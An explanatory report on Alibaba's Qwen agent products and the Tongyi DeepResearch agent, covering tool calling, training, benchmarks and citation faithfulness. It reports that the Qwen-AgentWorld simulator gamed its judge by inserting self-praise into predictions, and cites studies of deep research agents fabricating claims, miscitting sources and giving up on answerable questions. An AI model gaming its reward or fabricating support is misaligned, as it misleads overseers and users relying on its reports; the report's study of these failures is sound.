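# Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch and Qwen Agent Models

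## What agent models, tools and cloud services does Alibaba offer?

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, develops a large family of language models called Qwen (千问, or Qianwen, in Chinese). On its own, a language model can only produce text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Alibaba also builds agents, which are language models that work in a loop, choosing an action such as a web search, receiving the result and continuing until they finish the task. The company offers agents as downloadable models, as a programming framework, as a cloud service on which customers build their own, and inside a consumer app that tens of millions of people open every day.

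The Qwen team develops Alibaba's general models and signs their launch posts, such as the one presenting Qwen3-Max in September 2025 (Qwen, 2025). Tongyi DeepResearch, the research agent, comes instead from a group at Tongyi Lab, Alibaba's AI research unit. In Tongyi Lab's *DeepResearch Team*, the group's members describe their field as AI search, agents and retrieval (finding the documents a model needs for its answer). According to TechNode's *Alibaba unifies AI branding under Qwen* (2026), Alibaba brought its large models under the single name Qwen in early March 2026 but kept the name Tongyi Lab for the research unit. Products that predate the change, including Tongyi DeepResearch, still carry the older brand.

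Tongyi DeepResearch is a deep research agent, which searches and reads many sources to answer a hard question or write a report. Tongyi Lab released it with open weights, so anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run it on their own machines, subject to a licence. It has about 30 billion parameters but, according to IBM's *Deep research on a dime*, activates only about 3 billion for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes the model faster and cheaper to run than its full size would suggest. Its training included reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

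### How a tool call works

An agent acts through tool calling, also known as function calling. The model writes a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Alibaba Cloud's *Function Calling*, a guide for developers from the company's cloud arm, sets out five steps, with a question about the weather in Beijing as the example:

1. The application sends the model the user's question together with a description of each available tool. Here there is one tool, `get_current_weather`. The description consists of its name, a sentence on when it is useful, and the one piece of information it requires, a location.
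2. The model returns either an ordinary answer or a request. The request is a short piece of JSON, a text format for structured data, with the name of the tool and the location "Beijing".
3. The application reads the request and runs the tool. (The tool in the example is a dummy that picks sunny, cloudy or rainy at random. A real one would query a weather service.)
4. The application adds the result, "cloudy", to the conversation and calls the model a second time.
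5. The model writes a reply for the user: it is cloudy in Beijing.

In step 5 the model may call another tool, in which case the application goes back to step 3. The sample code does this with a loop that runs until the model stops calling tools. This loop is enough to turn tool calling into a basic agent.

The model never contacts the weather service directly. It acts only through other people's software, so a call can be stopped at several points. The developer can leave a tool out of the list in step 1. The model may answer without using a tool in step 2, but this is not a reliable safeguard. Qwen's own guide, *Function Calling*, cautions that a model will not always follow the protocol, even with a proper template. Step 3 is the decisive point, because the application can check the details of the call before executing it, and can refuse it or hold it until a person approves. The operator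 of the outside service can also refuse the request, for example because the agent's account has permission to read a database but not to change it. By step 4 the email has been sent or the money has moved, and withholding the result from the model does not reverse the action.

Alibaba Cloud advises that tools should only read information by default. It also advises developers not to give the model direct access to tools that run arbitrary code, delete files, alter databases or transfer money. A human user should take the final step in any irreversible operation, such as sending an email the model has drafted.

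The sample code on the same page contains none of these checks. It runs the weather function as soon as the model outputs a tool call, whatever tool name the call contains. This is harmless with a single dummy tool, but a developer who copies the sample and swaps in a payment function will have an agent that makes payments without asking for confirmation.

Alibaba Cloud recommends passing a model no more than 20 tools. Each tool's description takes up room in the prompt, customers pay for it as input, and a model choosing among hundreds of tools picks the wrong one more often. If an application has more than 20, a search step or a smaller, cheaper model can first select the tools that fit the user's question.

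### What Qwen-Agent adds to a bare model

On its own, a Qwen model only generates text. Qwen-Agent, a free Python framework, supplies much of the rest of what an agent needs. The Qwen team also uses it in the backend of Qwen Chat, its chat service.

Much of what Qwen-Agent does is translate between the model and the application. It puts tool descriptions into the text format the model uses, and converts the model's reply into a tool name and arguments that ordinary code can use. In Qwen's example, a user asks for the temperature in San Francisco now and tomorrow, and gives the date as 30 September 2024. The model writes two requests in one turn, one for the current temperature and one for 1 October, and Qwen-Agent converts both into a form the application can run.

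Some older tool-calling templates rely on stop words, at which the software halts the model and looks for a tool request. The Qwen team advises against these templates for models that reason in writing before they answer, because such a model may write a stop word in its reasoning and trigger unintended behavior. Even with the recommended template, a request can be malformed, so the team tells developers to have a fallback ready in any product that customers use.

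Qwen-Agent can also connect a model to tools that other people have written, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to outside programs and data. A developer lists the MCP servers to use, and the agent can then call the tools they provide. In one short example, Qwen gives the agent a server for the current time, another for fetching web pages and a built-in code interpreter, then asks it to introduce the latest developments on the Qwen blog. Other examples in *Qwen-Agent*, a copy of the project's front page, give the agent access to a database or to files in a folder that the developer names.

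A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens. For long documents, Qwen-Agent can use retrieval, which finds the passages relevant to the question and puts only those into the prompt. The Qwen team says this works for documents of a million tokens and costs less than having a model read the whole text.

The code interpreter is the riskiest of these additions, since it lets the model write and run programs. In January 2025, Qwen stated in the repository that the interpreter was "not sandboxed", meaning that code ran directly on the user's machine with no isolated environment to limit what it could reach. The team asked users not to use it for dangerous tasks or in live services. The newer notice, in the documentation hosted at Mintlify, describes an interpreter that runs inside Docker, a program that separates software from the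 rest of the computer. The code can access only the working folder that the developer specifies. The notice calls this isolation "basic" and still urges caution in live services.

This is a clear but modest improvement. Limiting the files a program can see does not by itself stop it from opening network connections, and the working folder may well contain something valuable. Old copies of the warning are still in circulation, so developers have to check which version of the framework they have installed.

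Alibaba's guidance on code interpreters is not entirely consistent. Its cloud documentation names a code interpreter as an example of a tool that developers should keep away from the model, while the standard Qwen-Agent examples give the model one in a single line of code. The two are compatible if the sandbox is good enough, but developers have to check for themselves what the agent can reach from inside it.

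### Building agents in Model Studio

Companies that do not want to run models themselves can use Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's service for working with Qwen models and building applications on them. The service is known as Bailian in China, and its programming interface is called DashScope. According to *QwenCloud and Qianwen AI Platform (Qwen models)*, a documentation page for LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests on to many model providers, Alibaba has unified all three brands as QwenCloud outside mainland China and as Qianwen AI Platform inside it. The change is incomplete, as Alibaba Cloud's pages still used the name Model Studio in early December 2026 and the old DashScope addresses continued to work.

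Customers build agents there with a visual tool called Flow Agent. Alibaba Cloud's *Overview* divides it into agent applications and workflow applications. For an agent application, the customer writes instructions in ordinary language and attaches document collections and MCP services, with no programming needed. The model then chooses each next step. Typical uses are customer support and answering questions about a company's internal documents.

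In a workflow application, the customer draws the steps as a diagram and fixes their order. The building blocks in Alibaba Cloud's *Workflow application* include calls to a model, calls to outside services and small programs. One example is a travel planner that takes a destination and returns flights, accommodation and sights. Workflows suit order processing and multi-stage approvals. They are less flexible than agents, but the customer knows in advance which action can follow which and can add a human check where it is needed.

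New agent applications on Alibaba Cloud use Agent 2.0 by default. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Agent Application (Agent 2.0)*, the agent now plans for itself when to consult a document collection or an MCP service, and in what order. Customers can see the whole chain of planning, execution and reflection, whereas the previous version displayed only the final result. This record makes it much easier to work out afterwards why an agent did something, but it does not stop a call already under way.

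With an updated version of Qwen3-Max, Alibaba Cloud added ready-made tools for web search, extracting text from web pages and interpreting code, all available in the mode in which the model reasons before answering. When the cloud service runs a tool itself, the customer's own code can no longer block the call, so the customer depends on the service's controls. The navigation of Alibaba Cloud's *Workflow Application API Reference* also lists separate programming interfaces for managed agents, sandboxes, memory and document retrieval. Alibaba Cloud is phasing out an older interface, the Assistant API.

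Model Studio customers can give tools to Alibaba's own models and to those of other Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi). For deep research, Tongyi Lab's team page refers visitors to Alibaba Cloud under "Products & API", but Alibaba Cloud's list of models that accept a customer's own tools includes no deep-research model.

In its international edition, Alibaba Cloud limits the visual builder to users who had created applications before 21 April 2025. Other customers abroad can call the models directly or use Qwen-Agent. The company also announced more agent products for its global customers at a conference in Singapore in May 2026 (Alibaba Cloud, *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released*, 2026).

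### Agents in the Qwen app and other consumer services

Most people who encounter an Alibaba agent will do so in the Qwen app. TechNode cites analytics firm QuestMobile's figure of 73.5 million daily users and Alibaba's claim that users placed nearly 200 million orders through the app around the 2026 Lunar New Year, each with a single sentence. Placing an order spends money and has real-world effects, and Alibaba Cloud advises its own customers to require a human click for this kind of operation.

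In June 2026, the Qwen app began accepting agents from other companies. Wu reported in *Qwen opens platform to third-party AI Agents* (2026) that the first partners included KFC and the coffee chain Luckin. In early August, Alibaba added scheduled tasks, a research mode and a marketplace for agents, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Adds Scheduled Tasks and Office Assistant to Qwen App* (2026).

On 10 August, Alibaba launched the Qianwen Open Platform, where companies and developers can create their own agents. Sina's *千问开放平台上线* (2026) reports that each agent has its own chat space within the app and that the platform covers phones, personal computers and smart glasses. China Economic Review's *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers* (2026) gives two examples. An agent from the courier company SF Express remembers a user's address and arranges a delivery on request, and one from the fund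 company Yingmi looks at a user's portfolio and suggests investments.

In September, Alibaba offered phone manufacturers a package of agent functions to build into their devices. Zhang (2026) described the package in *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones*, on Alibaba's own news site.

Tongyi DeepResearch powers Gaode Mate, a travel planner in Alibaba's map app Amap, and Tongyi FaRui, a legal research assistant, according to VentureBeat's *The DeepSeek moment for AI agents is here*. Flanders-China's *Alibaba's open-source AI agent rivals OpenAI's Deep Research* adds that the map app uses the agent's web search to plan multi-day trips, and that the legal assistant uses it to find case law with citations that Alibaba calls "verified". Both articles rely on what Alibaba announced when it released the model, and they establish that the integrations exist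 but not how well they work.

### From Tongyi DeepResearch to Qwen4-Max

Tongyi Lab released Tongyi DeepResearch on 17 September 2025 (Deep News, *Alibaba Open-Sources Tongyi DeepResearch, Outperforming OpenAI and DeepSeek Flagship Models*, 2025). The code and model were free to download. The same month, the Qwen team presented Qwen3-Max, which is more than thirty times as large, but did not release its weights.

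Alibaba has published the weights of most Qwen models, but for a long time it did not publish those of the largest, which carry the name Max. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max* notes that Qwen3-Max was closed like the Max models before it. Qwen3.7-Max, a 2026 update for coding and scientific work, was also closed, and customers could use it only through Alibaba's services, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports.

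Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model that anyone could download, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The Qwen team released it on 3 August 2026 and promised the weights for the following week, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. The team designed it to work on a task for days at a time, as The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks with 2.4 trillion parameters* explains. The open version handles only text, while the one on Alibaba's servers also accepts images. The model is far too large for an ordinary computer, so the open release mainly benefits companies and research groups with large servers.

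Alibaba has gone back to closed weights with Qwen4-Max, its current flagship. The model became generally available through QwenCloud on 16 November 2026, after a limited preview from 11 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). It is as large as its predecessor but activates only 71 billion parameters per token. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch post, the Qwen team intends to publish the weights of smaller Qwen4 models but has not promised to do so for Qwen4-Max.

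*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) is therefore misleading when it contrasts the model with "earlier Qwen flagships", because among the Max models the contrast holds only for Qwen3.8-Max. The difference still matters to users. Anyone who has downloaded Qwen3.8-Max can keep, modify and test it without asking Alibaba, and Alibaba cannot take it back. Qwen4-Max is available only on Alibaba's terms. The company can monitor how customers use it and correct faults centrally, while outside researchers can examine it only through the service.

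## How does Tongyi DeepResearch work, and how was it trained?

Tongyi DeepResearch is easier to study than Qwen4-Max because Tongyi Lab published its weights and a detailed account of its training. The model has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active per token (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*). The team built it on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a general Qwen model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or use tools.

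One of the agent's training questions describes an army officer who governed a territory in western North America and whose report on a mineral discovery led to a commemorative coin. The officer's mounted unit later changed its name, and the agent has to find the regiment it swapped places with in the 1930s. The answer is the 12th Cavalry Regiment. A single search won't find it, because the agent has to identify the officer, then the unit, then its new name before it can look for the swap.

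### Five tools

The agent has five tools:

- Search sends one or more queries to Google and returns the top ten results for each, with a title, a short extract and a web address.
- Visit takes a list of web pages and a goal, such as finding the year in which a regiment changed its name. Software extracts the text of each page, and a separate language model passes on only what is relevant to the goal.
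- Google Scholar searches academic publications.
- The Python interpreter runs programs that the agent writes, inside a sandbox, and returns whatever they print.
- The file parser turns documents, audio and video into text, from which a separate model answers the agent's question.

When the agent visits a page, it receives another model's summary instead of the page itself. This saves a lot of space, but if the summary drops a qualification or gets a date wrong, the agent won't detect the error unless it finds the same fact elsewhere.

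*WebDancer* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented the team's earlier agent, which could only search and visit pages. Tongyi DeepResearch's newer tools let it do calculations and work with a user's own files.

### ReAct and context management

At each step, the model writes a thought (τ), chooses an action (a), which is usually a tool call, and receives an observation (o), the tool's result. It can keep track of these steps in two ways.

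In ReAct mode, the model sees everything that has happened so far:

τₜ, aₜ ~ π( · | Hₜ₋₁ )

In this formula, π is the model, and H is the history of all earlier thoughts, actions and observations. The model generates its next thought and action from that whole history. The team chose ReAct for its simplicity, arguing that elaborate hand-built frameworks tend to become obsolete as models improve.

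The drawback is that the history keeps growing. *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies two resulting problems. The model has less and less room to reason, which leads to hasty conclusions, and irrelevant pages and early mistakes stay in its context until the end.

Context management mode replaces the history with a report that the model rewrites at every step:

Sₜ, τₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | Sₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ )

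S is the report. At each step, the model receives the question, the previous version of the report, and the last action and its result. The formula leaves out the question because it never changes. The model writes an updated report, a new thought and the next action, and the software discards everything else. The input is therefore about as long at step 500 as at step 5. Chen and colleagues let an agent take up to 2,048 steps in a workspace of 40,000 tokens, though on average it stopped after about 80 steps.

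The researchers also compared the report-writing agent with one that kept its full history. The full-history agent had the same training data and a larger context window of 64,000 tokens, but it scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average across six benchmarks. When the researchers replaced some of its training data with examples from the report-writing agent, its average rose by 5.4 points, so some of the report-writing agent's advantage probably comes from better search habits that either kind of agent can learn.

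With context management, the model has to choose what to record before it's clear what will matter. If the agent reads a page about the commemorative coin and records the year but not the name of the officer's unit, it must find the name again to use it later. A mistake in the report can do more harm than an omission, because the page that would expose it is no longer in the context. In ReAct mode, the evidence remains available for as long as it fits in the context window.

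### Heavy Mode

Heavy Mode spends more computing power on a single question. Several agents work on it in parallel, each in context management mode, and each produces a final report and an answer. A further model then combines them:

final answer = Synthesis( (S¹, answer¹), …, (Sⁿ, answerⁿ) )

*WebResearcher* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method. The reports must be short because the full trajectories (complete records) of just two or three agents might not fit in the combining model's context window. Heavy Mode improves benchmark scores, but with n agents it costs roughly n times as much to run. The combining model can see where the agents disagree, but it works from their reports rather than the underlying sources, so an error that most agents share is likely to reach the final answer.

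### Mid-training

The team began with mid-training, which continues pre-training's next-token prediction on text about agents at work. Ordinary base models are trained mostly on web pages, which contain few examples of someone planning a search or reacting to a tool's output. The team argues that without mid-training, the later stages would have to teach these skills and refine the model's behaviour at the same time, and the two aims would conflict.

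Mid-training had two stages. The first used a context length of 32,000 tokens. The second extended it to 128,000 and added many examples of 64,000 tokens or more, so that the model could learn to stay coherent over long tasks. The team mixed in a little general text throughout to preserve the model's broader abilities.

*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which used about 200 billion tokens in the first stage and 100 billion in the second. Paying for real web searches on that scale would have been far too expensive, so the researchers generated the data without running any tools. For some examples, a language model analysed a question and proposed a first action, and another model judged whether that action would probably find the necessary facts. They had found that a good first step was a strong sign that an agent would finish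 the task.

The researchers built other examples from old trajectories, including failed ones. For each step, a language model wrote several alternatives to the agent's original action. The researchers shuffled the options, marked the original choice, added its recorded result, and stated at the end whether the attempt had succeeded. The model could then learn about choosing between actions, whereas simple imitation would have shown it only one path.

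To test the benefit of mid-training, Su and colleagues gave the same later training to the plain Qwen3 base model and to their mid-trained version. They did this with three sets of training data, and each time the mid-trained version scored about six points higher on average.

### Making hard questions

The later stages require difficult questions with known answers. These are slow and expensive for people to write, so the team generates them automatically. Software first builds a knowledge graph, a network of linked people, places and events, by following connections at random and searching the web for facts. It also collects tables from real websites. It then turns part of this material into a question.

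The next step is to make the question harder by obscuring its details. The regiment question refers to an officer (Richard Mason), a unit (the First Dragoons) and a discovery (Californian gold) without naming them, so the agent has to work out each one from a vague description. WebDancer used a similar technique, replacing a name in a simple question with a description that required another search. Each replacement leaves the answer unchanged, so the number of replacements controls the difficulty.

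The team creates PhD-level research questions with the system described in *WebResearcher*. An agent with search tools and Python repeatedly rewrites a simple question to make it harder. Another agent then tries to answer it, first without tools and then with them. If the agent succeeds without tools, the system rejects the question as too easy. If it succeeds only with tools, the system keeps the question. If it fails both times, the system discards the question or sends it to a human expert, since the question may be faulty.

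These checks miss some errors. One chemistry question, which the team presents as an example of PhD-level work, requires calculating how much longer a silicon-nitrogen bond becomes and naming the orbital interaction that weakens most. The reference answer omits the calculation and names an interaction with a silicon-carbon bond, which neither of the two molecules in the question contains, so a correct answer would not match it.

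### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate strong open-weight models' attempts to answer the synthetic questions. The team kept only high-quality attempts that showed a variety of approaches. The examples covered both ReAct and context management. More than a fifth were longer than 32,000 tokens and included over ten tool calls.

This stage teaches the model to succeed often enough that it can learn from its successes during reinforcement learning. When Wu and colleagues skipped it for WebDancer, the agent answered only 5% of the questions on one benchmark, even with three tries at each.

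### Reinforcement learning and its reward

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. WebDancer instead received 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for following the required format. The team dropped the format reward for Tongyi DeepResearch because the model had already learned the format during fine-tuning.

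The model learns from each attempt's advantage, which is how much better or worse the attempt did than others at the same question. Suppose the model tries a question eight times and succeeds three times. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and each wrong attempt has 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. Training makes what the model wrote in the correct attempts more likely and what it wrote in the wrong ones less likely.

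The team makes these estimates less noisy by using a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. For a correct attempt, two of the other seven are correct, so the advantage is 1 − 2/7, or about +0.714. For a wrong attempt, three of the other seven are correct, so it is 0 − 3/7, or about −0.429.

If all eight attempts at a question fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Before training starts, the team therefore removes questions that the model always or never solves. As the model improves, a separate process looks for questions that have become moderately difficult for it, and these replace the ones it has mastered.

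The team also leaves some failures out of the calculation, such as attempts that hit the length limit before giving an answer. In early experiments, learning from all failures made training unstable and could eventually ruin the model.

This reward is simple and hard to dispute, provided the reference answer is right, but it does not directly score the sources an agent uses or whether its report describes them faithfully. An agent that guesses the 12th Cavalry Regiment earns the same 1 as an agent that checks every link in the chain, while a careful, well-sourced report that ends with the wrong regiment earns 0. Good research habits still tend to increase the reward because they lead to correct answers more often, but the reward does not penalise a false citation beside a correct answer. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that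 short-answer benchmarks often fail to capture open-ended research and the checking of sources against each other.

### Context limits and model averaging

The team compared reinforcement learning with context limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens. All three models improved, and the 64,000-token model earned the highest reward. Its responses grew longer during training, while those of the 48,000-token model stayed about the same length and those of the 32,000-token model became shorter. According to the team, the 32,000-token model could earn rewards only by finding more concise solutions.

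However, the comparison favours the model with the 64,000-token limit, because the team used a 64,000-token model to choose the questions for all three. Some of those questions may have been impossible to solve within 32,000 tokens. The experiment shows that a tight limit can teach a model to be brief, but it didn't test how well a model with a lower limit would do with questions chosen to suit it.

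Finally, the team combined several variants of the model with different strengths by taking a weighted average of their parameters. This works because all the variants come from the same base model. The team reports that, with no further training, the merged model performs about as well in each area as the variant that is strongest there.

### Why not train only on the live web?

The live web is the most realistic place to train a research agent, but it is expensive and unreliable. Pages and search results change, so the same action can lead to different results a week later. Every search costs money, and services limit how many requests they accept. Tools also fail, and then it is hard to tell whether the agent made a bad decision or a website was down. Wu and colleagues found that WebDancer's results fluctuated, and that changing the randomness of the model's output made little difference.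 They attributed much of the fluctuation to changes in the web.

The team therefore used three kinds of environment:

| Environment | What the agent gets back | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prior world | Nothing; the model writes plans and actions from what it already knows | No feedback from reality |
| Simulated | Results from a local copy of Wikipedia from 2024 | Limited coverage |
| Real world | Results from live search engines and websites | Cost and instability |

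Mid-training relied mainly on the prior world and simulated environments. For reinforcement learning, the team tested its methods on the Wikipedia copy, then trained the final model with real tools. During that final training, stored results, automatic retries and a backup search service protected the agent from some of the web's instability.

The team concluded that good data and a stable environment matter more for this kind of training than the choice of algorithm. Results from its related projects are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues gained less than one point on average by replacing a standard algorithm with their own, while Su and colleagues gained about six from mid-training. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different sets of benchmarks.

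### Qwen-AgentWorld

In June 2026, the Qwen team trained a language model to act as an agent's environment. The model, described in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), predicts what the real environment would return from the agent's latest action and the history so far. It covers seven kinds of environment, including search engines, command lines, Android phones and MCP tools. If an agent types a command, for example, the model writes the output or error message that a real computer would display. It comes in two sizes, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, and its training used more than 10 million records of real interactions.

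Qwen-AgentWorld also went through reinforcement learning, with another language model judging most of its predictions. Qwen-AgentWorld began to insert self-praise into these predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making the simulation more accurate. The team then based part of the reward on automatic checks and required exact matches wherever the correct output was predictable. Tongyi DeepResearch's reward is less vulnerable to such self-praise because it depends only on whether an answer is correct.

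Search is the hardest environment to simulate, because web content changes constantly and the model has to get facts right. The larger model scored about 38 out of 100 on simulating search, compared with 68 on software engineering. A simulated search engine could also teach an agent falsehoods, so the team invented entire worlds, such as one in which 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030. An agent cannot answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to search, and it is less likely to mistake what it finds for real facts.

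Agents that trained in these fictional worlds became better at real searches. In the first 60 steps of training, a small agent using simulated search reached 50.3% on a test of collecting information from the web, while one using a live search engine reached 45.6%. But the team had told the simulator to keep full answers out of its search results, which forced the agent to open more pages. The live search engine had no such restriction, so the advantage may come from harder practice rather than from simulation itself.

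Simulation without such instructions was much less useful. For agents that use MCP tools, it slightly lowered the score on one benchmark and raised it by about three points on another. Zuo and colleagues found that the simulator is less accurate without a detailed description of the starting state, such as which files exist and what a database contains. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a later simulator that tackles this problem. Before responding to an agent, it consults rules and examples reconstructed from real interactions, along with a running record of everything that has changed during the session.

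## How well and how consistently do Alibaba's agents perform?

Tongyi DeepResearch was among the strongest research agents available when Tongyi Lab released it in September 2025, despite its small size. Newer models have since overtaken it. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly in the team's own tests, alongside the scores of o3, a leading OpenAI model at the time.

| Test | What it asks | Tongyi DeepResearch | Heavy Mode | OpenAI o3 |
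|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions in many academic subjects | 32.9 | 38.3 | 24.9 |
| BrowseComp | Facts that are very hard to find on the web | 43.4 | 58.3 | 49.7 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | Similar questions about the Chinese web | 46.7 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| GAIA | Assistant tasks that take several steps and tools | 70.9 | – | – |
| xbench-DeepSearch | Difficult search questions | 75.0 | – | 67.0 |
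| WebWalkerQA | Information deep inside a website | 72.2 | – | 71.7 |
| FRAMES | Questions that combine facts from several documents | 90.6 | – | 84.0 |

The agent could make up to 128 tool calls per question. The team ran each test three times and reported the average score, known as Avg@3. For Humanity's Last Exam, the team used only the 2,154 text-only questions. Other language models did most of the grading. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o graded both BrowseComp tests, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B graded GAIA and WebWalkerQA. Automatic grading is less of a concern here than it would be for long reports, because comparing a short answer with a reference answer is fairly easy.

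The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* claims that the agent consistently surpassed other systems, including o3, but its own results contradict this. On the six tests with scores for both, Tongyi DeepResearch led on four and o3 led on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model, also beat Tongyi DeepResearch on BrowseComp-ZH, with 49.2, as did OpenAI's deep research agent on BrowseComp, with 51.5. Heavy Mode beat o3 on BrowseComp and tied with it on BrowseComp-ZH, but it used several agents on each question. It would be fairer to say that a small, free model beat much larger open-weight models on almost every test, and o3 on most.

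These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, more than twice Tongyi DeepResearch's score. The two companies may not have used exactly the same questions, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### The same question, a different answer

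The team also reported Pass@3, the share of questions that the agent answered correctly in at least one of three runs. It is much higher than the average:

| Test | Avg@3 | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.9 | 45.9 |
| BrowseComp | 43.4 | 59.64 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 46.7 | 63.67 |

If the agent gave the same answers every time, the two columns would be identical. The gap between them can be used to calculate a minimum for how inconsistent the agent was. For every 100 BrowseComp questions, three runs at an average of 43.4% produce about 130 correct answers. About 60 questions received at least one correct answer, which leaves about 70 more. Each question the agent got right all three times accounts for two of those 70, so there can be at most 35 such questions. The agent was therefore right in some runs and wrong in others on at least 24 of every 100 questions. The same calculation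 for Humanity's Last Exam gives at most 26 questions that it always got right and at least 19 on which it was inconsistent.

The team notes that the average score was close to the best of the three runs and takes this as a sign of robustness. That is true of the overall score, because lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel out across BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, but a user who asks a single question doesn't benefit from this averaging.

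A user who runs the agent once can expect the average score at best, and only on questions like those in the test. A user who runs it three times may get three different answers and, without an answer key, can't expect to match the Pass@3 score, which counts a question as correct if any of the three answers is right. Choosing the most common answer helps only if the agent doesn't keep making the same mistake.

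Heavy Mode is a more realistic way to benefit from repeated attempts, because it combines them without an answer key. On BrowseComp it scores 58.3, close to the Pass@3 score. On Humanity's Last Exam it closes less than half the gap between Avg@3 and Pass@3. The comparison is rough, since Heavy Mode also handles context differently, but it suggests that recognising a correct answer can be a separate problem from finding one.

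Coding agents' scores also vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of several agents, including some built on Qwen3-32B, on *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 real software problems. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, did not solve the problem. With one agent framework, the variation in Qwen3-32B's score rose from 0.7% to 1.2% when the researchers set the temperature to zero. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement on this benchmark and about 36 for a one-point improvement. Tongyi DeepResearch's half-point lead over o3 on WebWalkerQA, a different test, comes from three runs and is therefore very weak evidence that it performs better.

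Long reports may be even less repeatable than short answers. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) tested one commercial deep research agent by giving it the same prompt ten times. The overlap between each pair of reports was measured as the number of items they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The median overlap was about 12% for named entities, such as organisations and people, and just over 1% for cited web pages. Other agents may be more consistent, but a user who wants to check a report's sources should save the report, because a second run may cite almost entirely different pages.

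### Limitations that Tongyi Lab acknowledges

The team lists five limitations of Tongyi DeepResearch:

- Its context window of 128,000 tokens is too small for the most complex tasks.
- The team had not yet released a larger version.
- Its reports need to become more faithful to their sources and closer to what users want.
- Its reinforcement learning is not efficient enough.
- Its training focused on specific instructions and a fixed set of tools.

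The agent's BrowseComp score kept rising as the team allowed it more steps and more context, so the limited context window measurably lowers its performance. Developers may want to replace the agent's search engine or connect it to a company database, but because its training was narrow, it is hard to tell from the benchmark scores how it would perform with tools it has never used.

For most users, though, the most important item on the list is the reports' faithfulness, which none of the tests in the first table measures.

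### Weak citations and unsupported claims

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), the AI Agent Team at the phone manufacturer OPPO tested Tongyi DeepResearch and 11 other systems on FINDER, a benchmark of 100 research tasks written by experts. Tongyi DeepResearch received the lowest score for report quality, 30.06, compared with 50.95 for Google's Gemini Deep Research. Only about 18% of its citations were accurate, compared with 66% for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, although a few systems did worse. Its reports averaged fewer than three valid citations.

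Yet Tongyi DeepResearch came second when its reports were checked against the experts' list of requirements for each task, such as how the report should be structured and which points it should address. It met 67.5% of them, more than either Gemini or o3. Its reports seem to have covered what they should, but without backing it up with evidence. This fits the agent's training reward, which did not take citations into account.

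The quality score may favour reports that resemble Gemini Deep Research's, because it measures each report against one that Gemini wrote. Some of the researchers had also worked on AFM, a competing open model in the comparison. Neither problem explains the low citation accuracy, which depends on whether the cited pages support the text.

Alibaba offers a separate research product, Qwen Deep Research. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, compared it with five other agents. They divided each agent's notes and final report into individual claims and checked them against the pages the agent had retrieved. About 11% of Qwen's claims were fabricated, meaning nothing it had found supported them. For another 11%, the agent had found supporting evidence but cited a different page. These figures were close to those of Gemini (11% and 11%) and OpenAI (15% and 7%).

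Fabricated claims and wrong citations need different fixes, although in both cases a user who checks the citation will find that the page doesn't support the claim. If only the citation is wrong, the claim may well be true, and another search could confirm it.

The researchers also gave each agent 50 short-answer questions, half of which they had altered so that no answer existed. Qwen correctly rejected 72% of the impossible questions, while Gemini rejected none. However, Qwen answered none of the 25 answerable questions correctly, even though the researchers ran each question twice and accepted a correct answer from either run. It reported finding no answer to 60% of all the questions, so it must have given up on roughly half of the answerable ones. Its good record on impossible questions therefore partly reflects a general tendency to give up.

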